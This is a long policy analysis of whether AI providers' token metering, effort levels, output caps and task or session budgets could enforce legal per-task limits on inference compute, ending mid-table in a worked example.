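# AI providers' metering and caps on reasoning effort as a means of enforcing per-task compute limits

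## Reasoning effort, per-task limits and the case for using providers' meters

Companies that sell access to AI language models meter and limit their customers' use because computation is expensive and often scarce. They charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, let customers choose how much reasoning the model does on a question, and cap what each account may use in a given period. The computation used on a question also affects how good the answer is, which interests people who study AI regulation. If extra computation makes a model more capable, including at tasks that could cause serious harm, a government might want to limit the computation used on any single task. Providers already seem to have much of what they would need to enforce such a limit.

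### Tokens, reasoning models and agentic loops

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. It writes one token at a time, and each requires a new round of arithmetic using the model's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training. Inference compute is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. A given model uses more inference compute when it processes more tokens, but token counts are a less reliable way to compare compute between models, because a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one.

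A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in late 2024. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) explains in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the working helps the model break a problem into parts, catch its own mistakes and change its approach. The tokens in this working are called reasoning tokens. Providers, the companies that run models and sell access to them, often hide these tokens from customers but bill them as output. Many providers also offer an effort setting, such as low, high or max, that guides how much the model thinks without fixing an amount.

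Longer tasks take more than one request to the model. To repair a program, for example, a model reads the files, runs the tests, changes a few lines and runs the tests again, with a new request for each step. This series of model requests and tool calls is called an agentic loop. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran such loops on a large scale for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). On a set of very hard mathematics problems, the researchers gave each model a command line, Python and up to 10 million tokens per attempt, counting everything the model read, thought and wrote. Each request was limited to 16,000 reasoning tokens. An attempt could therefore use millions of tokens even though no single request was unusual, which matters for any rule that limits compute per task.

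### Why more thinking can raise performance

Each token depends on the tokens before it, so the model can build on intermediate results it has written down. More tokens also let it abandon a bad approach and start again. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and policy writers at Google DeepMind compared o1 at high effort with GPT-4o, the older model that probably served as its base. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and o1 scored 77%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Part of the gain came from extra training in how to reason, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of longer thinking.

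The experiment by McFadyen and colleagues comes closer, because it followed the same six models as their token use grew. Anthropic and OpenAI had released the models between May 2025 and March 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 percentage points on average. On FrontierMath, the mathematics set, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens also added about 12 points, but that estimate has a margin of 11 points either way and is based on only 12 problems. On other benchmarks, the extra tokens added almost nothing. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software repairs, rose by 0.3 points when the budget nearly doubled to 30 million tokens, and scores on HealthBench, a medical test, barely changed between 16,000 tokens and 10 million.

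Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from feedback rather than reasoning. In half the runs, the researchers told the model whether each submitted answer was right. Scores rose 15.5 points in those runs and 8.3 points in the others. On hacking exercises, which are more directly relevant to misuse, all ten models tested were still improving at a budget of 50 million tokens, though they were also told whether they had succeeded.

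*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the differing returns from extra reasoning to how good the model already is at the task. A model too weak for the task mostly repeats its failures, while one that finds the right line of reasoning some of the time gains greatly from more attempts. A model that already solves most of the questions has little left to gain. A million tokens may therefore be wasted on one task and decisive on another, so no single figure converts tokens into capability.

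### The trouble with training-compute thresholds

Existing rules mostly set thresholds for a different quantity, the computation used in training. The standard unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Developers of such models have extra duties to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). These provisions have applied since August 2025 and have been enforceable since 2 August 2026, following the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). California uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

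Training compute is a practical measure for regulators. Epoch AI and its co-writers point out that developers roughly allocate it before training starts, that auditors can examine it afterwards, and that it allows comparison between companies. It is not an exact measure of capability, and the European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" even while defending a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, that helps decide which models count as general-purpose.

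Inference makes training compute a worse proxy, because users can spend very different amounts of computation running the same model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU regime with its revoked American counterpart and the emerging British one, and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act does require developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute, as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) notes, but the threshold that brings a model under those duties is still based on training compute.

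Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has made the best-known case that this is a serious gap. He starts from estimates that ten times more inference on a task can help as much as three to ten times more pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Somebody who cares about only a few important tasks can afford a very large multiple on those. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's line, might then use 10,000 times more inference and perform like a model trained with 10^27. The figures follow roughly from a rule of thumb in his earlier Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, where each factor of ten in inference counts as 0.7 of a factor of ten in training:

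effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Each extra order of magnitude of inference counts as 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, so four add 2.8 and bring 10^24 to nearly 10^27. But Ord writes that current techniques often reach a plateau beyond which more computation doesn't help, and that the most capable models will probably still be the ones with the most training. In the October 2025 GovAI version, he does not want to abandon training thresholds.

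Fernando Ruiloba Portilla answered him in August 2026, in a project for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has called for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Ruiloba Portilla combined public benchmark scores with estimates of the models' training compute, sorted the results by number of tokens, and averaged the best scores in each group. Returns diminished in every period. Models with more training behind them also scored higher at any given number of tokens. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with a tenth of the training compute needed, by the author's figure, 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or about 25 times as much. (The two token counts behind the estimate, 1.6 million and 111,300, are in fact nearer a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders.)

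Ruiloba Portilla and Ord agree almost exactly on the rate of exchange between inference and training compute. If ten times more inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, then ten times more training compute is worth about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference. At that rate, matching an increase in training compute from 10^24 to 10^27 would take about 16,000 times more inference, instead of Ord's 10,000. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that anyone can keep trading at that rate for three orders of magnitude, because scores flatten out.

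The evidence on that question leans towards the reply for now, though less firmly than the charts suggest. The data are thin, mostly concern science and mathematics, and leave out sampling many answers and keeping the best. The number of tokens at which scores peak has also generally risen over time. McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau may come from the test itself, when a time or step limit cuts the model off. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in their study levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving.

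Regulators have a problem even if they don't accept Ord's extreme case. At the rate both authors use, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold, would need only about ten times the usual inference to match a model at the threshold on tasks where extra thinking helps. Moving the threshold does not solve this. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments were urging an update because tens of models would soon cross 10^25. The Commission can change the figure. Raising it would spare some models the extra duties, but would leave more models below the threshold that someone could strengthen with inference.

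### A limit on the task: trigger or ceiling

One remedy is to count training and inference compute together. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms, which has the same form as Ord's rule of thumb. As a legal test, this faces a difficulty Ord had already raised. Training thresholds regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". Once inference is counted, the same model can exceed the threshold for some customers but not others, and its developer cannot know in advance for which customers it will.

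A per-task limit is a legal rule that imposes a duty or a prohibition based on the inference compute spent on one task. It regulates the use of a model directly, and the training threshold could stay unchanged alongside it.

Such a limit can take two forms. A trigger lets the task continue but attaches duties to use above a certain amount, such as requiring the provider to keep a record, verify the customer's identity or notify an authority. A ceiling requires the task to stop at that amount. Both forms already appear in proposals about training. The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold is a trigger, since developers may exceed it if they take on the duties. According to Ruiloba Portilla, MIRI's Technical Governance Team has proposed an international agreement that includes both forms. It would require declaration, approval and oversight for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and would prohibit runs above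 10^24 FLOP.

The choice between a trigger and a ceiling matters more for inference than for training, because large inference tasks are common and mostly harmless. Suppose a law set the figure at 10 million tokens and a mathematician's agentic loop passed it. A trigger would create some paperwork for the provider, but a ceiling would end the work, possibly a few steps short of a proof. The exact number therefore needs a much stronger justification for a ceiling, since setting it too low stops useful work rather than just wasting the time of providers and officials. Any number would also become outdated, because models get more out of the same tokens as they improve. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one composite benchmark has been falling by a factor of 73 a year.

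The law would also have to define a single task. A customer can spend a million tokens on one long attempt at a problem or on ten short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts help most on self-contained questions and least when the model has to work in a changing environment. If the law treated each attempt as a separate task, its limit would not cover the combined computation of repeated attempts, which are one of the simplest ways to improve performance.

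### Five premises

Enforcing such limits through providers is appealing because it would require little that is new. Ansari makes the closest thing to a published case for it. He surveyed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as it stood in May 2026 and rated twenty ways of governing inference by their readiness. Per-request token counting and rate limiting both received the top grade, "currently deployable". He writes that changing an account's quota changes the amount of inference available to it "without requiring new infrastructure".

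His grades have a narrow meaning, though. They record that a commercial product exists, and he assesses separately how well it would stand up to someone trying to get round it. He treats models that people run on their own hardware as a gap in coverage. To get from a working commercial meter to an enforceable per-task limit, one has to accept five further premises:

1. Providers count what a limit would count. The figure on the meter has to follow the inference compute that the law is concerned with, closely enough to treat different models and tasks alike.
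2. Providers can stop a task at a set amount. Advice to the model to think less is not enough for this, and neither is a cap on one request if the agentic loop can simply send another.
3. Their count can be checked. A regulator, or an auditor on its behalf, must be able to establish that the reported figure is true without relying on the company that produced it.
4. One provider sees all of a task's use. The customer does not divide the work among several accounts or companies, or pass it through a reseller (a cloud platform or routing service that offers models made by others) in a way that hides the total.
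5. The users who matter go through such providers. The people whose large tasks would worry a government do not turn to self-hosting, that is, running a model on hardware they own or rent, with no provider to count tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters are public.

A ceiling needs all five, but a trigger doesn't require the power to stop a task, because the provider may file its report after the work has finished. If providers lacked that power, only ceilings would be ruled out. A bad measure would undermine both kinds of limit. If tokens turned out to be a poor guide to computation, the limit would catch the wrong tasks even if providers stopped every task on time and let any inspector check their records.

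If nobody outside the provider could check its count, a per-task limit would amount to a promise by the provider. That might be acceptable for a requirement to publish rough statistics, but it would be a weak basis for fines or for an agreement between governments that distrust each other.

If some users split tasks across accounts or ran models on their own hardware, the limit would still work for everyone who stayed within one metered account. But the people most willing to make the effort to evade it may well be those it was meant for. Ord observes that inference scaling helps an actor who needs high performance on just a few tasks, such as finding out how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, because it allows more models to reach the required level. Such a person would not need a large data centre. With a limit that held only for customers of a single provider, a government could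 still learn how much computation ordinary large tasks use and identify unusual ones, but it could not be sure that nobody was exceeding the limit elsewhere.

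## What the meter counts: reasoning tokens, bills and computation

Providers bill by the token, so premise 1 depends on how closely the tokens on a bill follow the computation behind them.

### From prompt to bill

Suppose a customer's program sends a 2,000-token question to a reasoning model, which writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer. The provider counts the question as input and the other 10,000 tokens as output. The customer receives the answer and a usage record, which lists the token counts for that request. OpenAI calculates the charge by multiplying the tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding the results.

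OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives GPT-6.2 Astra's prices as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The question therefore costs 1.6 cents and the output 40 cents, of which 36 cents pay for reasoning that the customer never reads. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning, offers a summary on request, and reports the number of reasoning tokens in the usage record. That number can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. If the model reaches the request's token limit while it is still reasoning, the response ends without any visible text, but the customer still pays for the reasoning.

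Anthropic's arrangement is almost the same. Its *Steering thinking* shows a sample record with 25 input tokens and 348 output tokens, 312 of them thinking, which leaves about 36 for the answer. The thinking figure counts the raw reasoning, not the summary, so customers who choose to see no thinking still pay for all of it. Google also charges for the model's full thoughts while returning only a summary, and its developer price list calls the rate "Output price (including thinking tokens)". In an example from Google Cloud's *Berpikir*, the Indonesian edition of its guide to thinking, a Gemini model uses 886 thinking tokens to solve x² + 4x + 4 = 0, out of 1,525 tokens for the whole exchange.

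The three companies lay out their records differently:

| Provider | Field for thinking | Does the output count include it? | What the customer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `output_tokens_details` | Yes | A summary, on request |
| Anthropic | `thinking_tokens` | Yes | A summary or nothing |
| Google | `thoughtsTokenCount` | No, it comes on top | A summary, on request |

An official who added thinking to output would get the right total for Google but would count Anthropic's thinking twice, turning 348 tokens into 660. Google includes stored input in its input count, according to *Class GoogleGenAiTokenUsage*, a page in the documentation of the LangChain4j programming library, while Anthropic lists it separately. A rule could resolve these differences by defining the counts. Ansari thinks a regulator who made such records compulsory "could expect near-term technical compliance".

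A model can generate far more hidden reasoning tokens than visible answer tokens. In June 2026 a developer posted two days of logs to Google's forum under the title *thinkingLevel*, complaining about the cost of simple requests at the low setting. Over 391 calls, the model had generated 50,748 answer tokens and 2.69 million thinking tokens, or 53 thinking tokens per answer token. Forty of the calls accounted for 90% of the thinking tokens. A regulator who looked only at the text customers receive would have missed nearly all of the tokens the model generated.

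Token totals are more reliable than the breakdown into thinking and answer tokens. Anthropic treats the output total as authoritative for billing and the thinking count as a breakdown "for observability". On Google's forum, the post *Gemini-3.1-pro-preview* reports that the thinking field was missing from the record at the low setting but present at medium and high. Another post, *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, traces a bill about 50 times higher than expected to thinking tokens that an outdated client library did not display. Subtracting the prompt and answer tokens from the total revealed them.

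That is one reason to limit total output rather than reasoning tokens alone. Another is that a model can reason in its answer, where a limit on reasoning tokens would not apply. Google Cloud warns that two of its older models may still write reasoning-style text after a customer has switched thinking off.

### Pro mode and the work behind one answer

A provider can also do several pieces of work for a single answer. On its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, OpenAI offers a pro mode for difficult tasks, which does more model work than the standard mode and takes longer. Pro mode is separate from the effort setting, so a customer can use it with low or high effort. OpenAI bills the tokens from all the model work that went into the final answer at the model's standard rates, so a pro answer costs more only because it uses more tokens.

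If the model makes five attempts of 20,000 tokens each and then returns a 1,000-token answer, the bill under this method covers at least 101,000 tokens, including any attempts that contributed little. A per-task limit would have to count repeated attempts in the same way. Pro mode shows that a provider can total them when it organises the attempts itself.

However, the total covers only one response. If a customer runs the five attempts as separate requests, each produces its own usage record, and the token counts don't show that the records belong together. The same is true of each request in an agentic loop run by the customer's own software. Somebody has to decide which records to add up to get a total for the task.

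Even within one request, the bill can omit computation. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* states that customers are charged only for requests that succeed, so a customer owes nothing if a request fails after the model has written 20,000 tokens. Gemini 4 models, which can write up to a million tokens in one response, have been an exception since 13 November 2026. When one of their responses passes 32,000 tokens, customers pay for the tokens they can retrieve even if the request later times out. A company's internal logs may well include the unbilled computation, but a regulator would have to ask for those logs rather than the invoices.

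### The same tokens, counted again

Adding up the records of a long task is difficult because the same text is counted repeatedly. A model does not retain earlier requests, so each new request in a conversation has to include the earlier text, which the provider counts as input again. To save work, providers use caching, which means they store the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the next request begins the same way. Reading from the cache is much cheaper than processing the text again, and on GPT-6.2 Astra it costs a twentieth of the normal input price.

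Anthropic publishes the output of a script that shows how this affects the count. The script gives Claude Opus 5.5 the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, which is 3,546 tokens long, and asks three questions about it in turn.

| Request | Stored in the cache | Read from the cache | Other input | Output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3,546 | 0 | 15 | 1,033 |
| 2 | 0 | 3,546 | 1,062 | 1,630 |
| 3 | 3,546 | 0 | 2,706 | 1,468 |

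In the second request, 1,048 of the 1,062 tokens of other input repeat the first question and the model's first answer. The third request lowers the effort setting, which makes the cached text unusable, so the model has to process the novel's opening again.

Counting each piece of text in the conversation once gives 7,720 tokens. Adding up every number in the three records gives 18,552. Subtracting what the model read from the cache gives 15,006, which is probably the closest of the three to the computation. If a law used the word "tokens" without defining it, it could mean any of these counts.

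The text sent back to the model can include earlier reasoning. Anthropic bills this reasoning as input. By default, some of its models keep the thinking from every earlier turn, while others keep only the last turn's. Google returns encrypted versions of the model's thoughts, which add to the customer's input tokens when the customer sends them back. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also use earlier reasoning by default, though OpenAI's guide lists no separate price for that. A provider can therefore bill the same thinking token once as output and then many more times as input.

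In an agentic loop the repetition soon outweighs the new work. Take a loop of 100 requests in which the model writes 2,000 tokens each time and all of them stay in the conversation. Ignoring the prompt and the tool results, the model writes 200,000 tokens. The second request includes 2,000 earlier tokens, the third 4,000 and the last 198,000. In general, for n requests of k tokens each:

tokens read again = k × n × (n − 1) / 2

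In this example, the model rereads 9.9 million tokens of earlier text. The records add up to 10.1 million tokens, about 50 times what the model wrote. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the new output would cost $8. Rereading the earlier text would cost about $4 with perfect caching, excluding the storage fee, and about $79 without caching.

In their research on inference scaling, McFadyen and colleagues gave models budgets of 10 million tokens for hard mathematics problems, which covered what the models read as well as what they wrote. A legislator who applied the same figure to output alone would allow far more thinking than the models in the experiment could have done.

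### From tokens to dollars

Once the definition is fixed, converting tokens to dollars is easy. At $50 per million output tokens, the rate OpenAI still charged for GPT-6 Astra in late November 2026, 100,000 thinking tokens cost $5. One request could contain that many, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a maximum of 128,000 output tokens. Comparable newer models cost a little less. The table combines OpenAI's rates with those in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing* and in Google Cloud's price list.

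| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 100,000 thinking tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (from 1 December 2026) | $20 | $2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | $1 |

These are standard rates, and the same tokens from the same model can cost more or less. Anthropic halves its prices for work submitted in batches and adds 10% when customers want the computation to run in the United States. OpenAI charges between $25 and $300 per million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra, depending on the processing mode. Google Cloud raises the output price of Gemini 3.1 Pro from $12 to $18 per million tokens when the input exceeds 200,000 tokens.

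### From tokens to FLOP

For an open-weight model, anyone can make a rough conversion to computation. To produce a token, the model multiplies each parameter it is using by a number and adds the result to a sum. That is two operations per parameter, so:

FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of their parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few groups for each token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token, according to Ruiloba Portilla. The smaller gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active.

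A million tokens on the larger model therefore take about 2 × 5.1 billion × 1 million, or 1.0 × 10^16 FLOP, compared with about 0.7 × 10^16 on the smaller one. A token from the larger model takes only about 1.4 times as much arithmetic, although the models' names suggest a factor of six. A million tokens on gpt-oss-120b take about a billionth of the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a per-task limit in FLOP would have to be far lower than the thresholds for training.

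The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each new token to the ones before it. Attention takes little computation for a short question, but its share grows with the length of the text and can become a large part of the total at hundreds of thousands of tokens. One attempt of a million tokens may therefore take much more computation than 100 attempts of 10,000, though the token count is the same.

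Dollars are a poor measure of FLOP, even for a single request to a single model. Input tokens need roughly as much arithmetic as output tokens, but on the price lists above they cost a fifth as much. A model can process many input tokens at once but has to write its output one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently. In the first example, the 2,000-token question made up a sixth of the tokens and probably about a sixth of the arithmetic, but only 4% of the bill.

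### Why a closed model's bill does not reveal its computation

Outsiders cannot convert tokens into computation for the leading commercial models, because the companies do not publish the number of active parameters. Processing 100,000 billed tokens takes 10^16 FLOP if the model has 50 billion active parameters and 10^17 if it has 500 billion, and the usage record does not show which figure applies. Ansari found that none of the companies he studied tells customers which experts a request activated or how much energy it used. He estimates that companies could report expert activity in two or three years if a regulator demanded it, since their systems already generate the data internally, but he calls energy figures for single requests "speculative".

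The model named in a request is also not always the one that answers it. In most Claude applications, when cybersecurity or biology safeguards flag a question sent to Fable 5.2, Anthropic automatically passes it to a less capable Opus model, which may well have a different number of active parameters. Some computation also never appears as tokens. In speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them, discarding those it would not have written. The rejected drafts use computation, but Ansari found no provider that accounts for the drafting model.

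Token counts from different companies can't be compared directly. Each company has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same page may produce different counts. Models also differ in how much they write to reach an answer. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. A lower count may mean that a model did less computation, or that a larger model did more computation per token.

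Price is a poor guide to computation because it has to cover hardware, electricity, staff and research, plus whatever margin the company can get. It also changes when the computation does not. Google Cloud sold output from Gemini 4 Carbon at an effective $10 per million tokens until a promotion ended on 30 November 2026, and at $20 from the next day. In September, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Fable 5.1 came out at the same input and output prices as its predecessor, but reading from the cache cost a fortieth of the input price instead of the usual tenth. A price might set a loose upper bound on the computation if companies do not sell at a loss for long, but even that assumption is doubtful in a market with this many promotions.

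### Which unit a rule could use

Tokens are the easiest unit to adopt because providers already count them for each request, including hidden reasoning. A law could require providers to report these counts immediately, but it would have to specify whether to include input and text read from the cache, and how to treat failed requests. Output tokens, including thinking, are probably the cleanest choice for a limit on reasoning, because text isn't counted again each time it is sent back to the model. But a limit of a million output tokens would allow much more computation on a large model than on a small one. To allow the same computation on both, a regulator would need a separate token limit for each model or class of models.

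Setting the limit in dollars partly solves that problem. Larger models usually cost more per token, and cached text, which takes little computation, costs little. Spending is also easy to add up across requests to different models. At the rates for output tokens, a limit of $40 would allow 800,000 tokens on GPT-6 Astra, a million on GPT-6.2 Astra and 4 million on GPT-6.2 Sol. But the provider sets the prices, so every price cut would loosen the limit, and a customer who paid three times the standard rate for OpenAI's fastest service would reach it after a third as many tokens.

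A rule could reduce these distortions by ignoring discounts. Anthropic already uses public list prices to calculate the spending ceilings that customers can set on its hosted agent sessions. A regulator could go further and assign each model and type of token a fixed weight that doesn't change with prices. Providers could then calculate a weighted token count from the records they have.

A regulator could not work out FLOP from existing bills or usage records, but providers could estimate them from the number of parameters each model uses and the length of the text. For a rough estimate, the regulator would need little more from providers than each model's active parameter count. A better estimate would also have to account for attention, drafting models and requests passed to another model. A limit in FLOP would come closest to limiting inference compute itself, but it would depend on figures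 that companies don't currently disclose.

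## Which settings limit a model's reasoning and which only guide it

A legal ceiling, in any unit, would work only if the provider could stop a task that reached it, which is premise 2. Customers already have several settings for how much a reasoning model thinks or spends, but the settings' names don't reliably indicate what they do. For example, a session budget stops the work, but a task budget doesn't.

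Besides the effort setting, three controls matter for a per-task limit. An output cap is a hard limit on the tokens, including thinking tokens, that a model generates in one request. A task budget is an advisory token allowance for a whole agentic loop, which the model receives as a countdown. A session budget is a spending ceiling for an agent session that the provider hosts.

| Control | Who sets it | What it covers | What happens at the limit |
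|---|---|---|---|
| Effort setting | The customer, or the provider's default | Thinking, text and tool calls in a response | There is no limit to reach |
| Output cap | The customer, up to the model's maximum | Everything the model generates in one request | Generation stops at once |
| Task budget | The customer | One agentic loop | The model should wrap up, but it can continue |
| Session budget | The customer | All model use in one hosted session, plus web searches and running time | The session pauses until the customer raises or removes the budget |

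The customer chooses the number in every case. The provider decides only the default effort level and the highest output cap a model accepts.

### Effort levels

Anthropic's *Effort* describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The company's current models have five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. At higher levels, the model thinks more often and at greater length, and may make more tool calls. At a low level, it still thinks about hard problems, but less than it would at a higher level.

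The level is therefore a poor predictor of how many tokens a request will use. In logs a developer posted to Google's forum about the low setting, the 40 most expensive calls averaged about 60,000 thinking tokens, and the other 351 averaged fewer than 800.

A regulator would probably worry most about the top level, max, which is also the least defined. Anthropic sets "no constraint on thinking length" at this level, although the request's output cap still applies. Anthropic warns that on Claude Fable 5.2, max costs more than xhigh, "often for only a small gain".

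OpenAI and Google describe their settings in much the same way. OpenAI offers up to seven values, from none to max, that guide how much the model thinks, and at any given level its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks. Google has called its setting a thinking level since Gemini 3. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) introduced the levels as "relative guidelines" that don't guarantee a number of tokens. Google warns that a model set to minimal, the lowest level, may still reason a little about complex tasks, while Google Cloud tells developers to expect some responses with no thinking even when they have set a level.

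The names of effort levels have no common meaning, which would complicate a law that regulated the levels themselves, for instance by requiring customers to identify themselves before they use max. Gemini 4 Carbon has three levels and stops at high. Gemini 4 Hydrogen adds xhigh, and neither has a max. Resellers can also change what a level means. Vercel's AI Gateway, which passes requests to models from many companies, has a shared effort setting. On Gemini 3 models, it translates low as low and every other level as high, so a customer who asks for medium gets high.

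Even within one company, the same effort level means different things on different models. Anthropic recalibrated the levels on Claude Sonnet 5.5, so a given level doesn't produce the same amount of thinking as it does on Sonnet 5. Anthropic compares Sonnet 5 at medium to the older Sonnet 4.6 at high. Claude Fable 5 at its lower settings often outperforms earlier models at xhigh. If a law restricted the max level, a provider could comply and then recalibrate the xhigh level to do the same work.

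Customers can also change how much a model thinks without changing the effort setting. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message to encourage thinking, or a phrase such as "Answer directly without deliberating" to discourage it. The discouraging phrase is unreliable on two newer models, and in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above. A rule about effort levels would therefore restrict only one of several ways to get more reasoning out of a model, and it would not show how much reasoning had taken place.

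### From thinking budgets to adaptive thinking

Some earlier reasoning models let the customer set a reasoning budget in tokens, which looked much more useful to a legislator. Google introduced its version, the thinking budget, with Gemini 2.5. It ranged from 128 to 32,768 tokens on Gemini 2.5 Pro and went up to 24,576 on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic had a similar setting called `budget_tokens`.

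Google's thinking budget was never a firm limit. Google Cloud's *Thinking* calls it a "soft limit", and Google says the model "might overflow or underflow" it, depending on the prompt. But each request included the budget, and the provider could read it before the model generated anything, so a law could have required providers to reject any request with a budget above, say, 30,000 tokens.

Both companies have since moved away from these numeric budgets. Google replaced them with levels in Gemini 3 in November 2025. It still accepts a numeric budget on those models to support older programs, but warns that using one may reduce performance on Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June 2026, returns an error if a request contains a thinking budget, and so does Claude Sonnet 5, from 30 June.

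Anthropic now uses adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to reason and for how long. It may answer a simple factual question immediately. In an agentic loop, the model usually does most of its reasoning on the first request and can skip it on later requests that only process the result of a tool call. "You don't set a thinking token budget," Anthropic tells developers. They can set an effort level, which guides the model, and an output cap, which is the only firm limit on a request.

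This is probably an improvement for most customers, who no longer have to guess how much thinking a question needs. The drawback for a rule-maker is that nobody states the amount in advance, so the provider can no longer screen requests by how much thinking they ask for. It learns how much the model has thought only as the tokens appear, and two requests with identical settings may differ a hundredfold in how much thinking they use.

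A regulator also couldn't easily ask providers to switch thinking off for customers who haven't identified themselves. Adaptive thinking is always on in Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI rejects requests that set effort to none on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. To comply, the providers would have to send those customers to a different model.

Losing the old budgets matters less than it might seem. Each budget applied to a single request, so a customer could have exceeded any total by sending more requests. The budgets also didn't count any reasoning written in the answer.

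### Output caps

The output cap, which Anthropic calls `max_tokens` and OpenAI calls `max_output_tokens`, is the only setting that works as a hard limit. The provider's software counts tokens as the model generates them and stops at the chosen number, even if the response is unfinished. Anthropic says Claude "never generates past it". The count covers both thinking and the answer, and at OpenAI it also includes formatting tokens that the customer doesn't see.

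When the model reaches the cap, the provider returns whatever text exists and marks the response as cut off. OpenAI gives it the status "incomplete". It recommends that developers new to these models leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output, because reasoning can use up a low cap before the answer begins. For the same reason, Anthropic advises setting the cap at 128,000 tokens, the model's maximum, when Sonnet 5.5 works as a coding agent.

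A legal ceiling on a single request would therefore be easy to enforce, because each provider would only have to lower the maximum its models accept. A ceiling of 128,000 tokens would change nothing for Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which already have that maximum.

Such a ceiling would need careful wording, because the amount of text in a token can vary even between one company's models. Anthropic says its newer models split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than its models before Claude Opus 4.7 did. A ceiling of 128,000 tokens would therefore have shrunk to the equivalent of about 98,000 old tokens without any change in the law.

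The larger problem is that every request in a loop has its own cap. If the cap is c tokens, a loop of n requests can generate up to:

maximum output = n × c

With a cap of 128,000 tokens per request, a hundred requests can generate 12.8 million tokens. Requests in an agentic loop may never reach the cap, because each one normally ends as soon as the model calls a tool.

Lowering the cap does not solve this and can increase the total computation. If a task needs 500,000 tokens of output, all kept in the conversation, a model with a cap of 125,000 tokens can finish in four requests and reprocesses 750,000 tokens. With a cap of 10,000, it needs 50 requests and reprocesses 12.25 million. Caching would remove most of the extra work, but the lower cap still would not reduce the computation. It might discourage impatient users, but a program that sends the additional requests is trivial to write.

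### Task budgets and the three sizes of one audit

Anthropic's task budget setting lets the customer set a target of at least 20,000 tokens for a whole task, including the model's thinking, tool calls, tool results and answer. Anthropic's servers insert a running count of the remaining tokens into the conversation so that the model can pace itself and finish with a summary instead of breaking off in the middle.

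Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a task budget as "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The model may exceed the budget if stopping would be more disruptive than completing the current action, and Anthropic's servers do not stop the model when the budget runs out. In the document's first code sample, the task budget is 64,000 tokens and the output cap is 128,000, so a single request could generate twice the budget before reaching the cap.

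Task budgets show how a provider counts the tokens used in a loop. In Anthropic's example, a customer gives Claude a budget of 100,000 tokens to check a program's code for security problems. Claude first requests a command that lists the outside software the program uses and checks it for known flaws. The customer's software runs the command and sends back the result, along with the conversation so far. Claude then searches the code for a risky function, receives the matches and writes its report.

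| Request | Tokens sent | New tool result | Tokens generated | Counted against the budget | Budget left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
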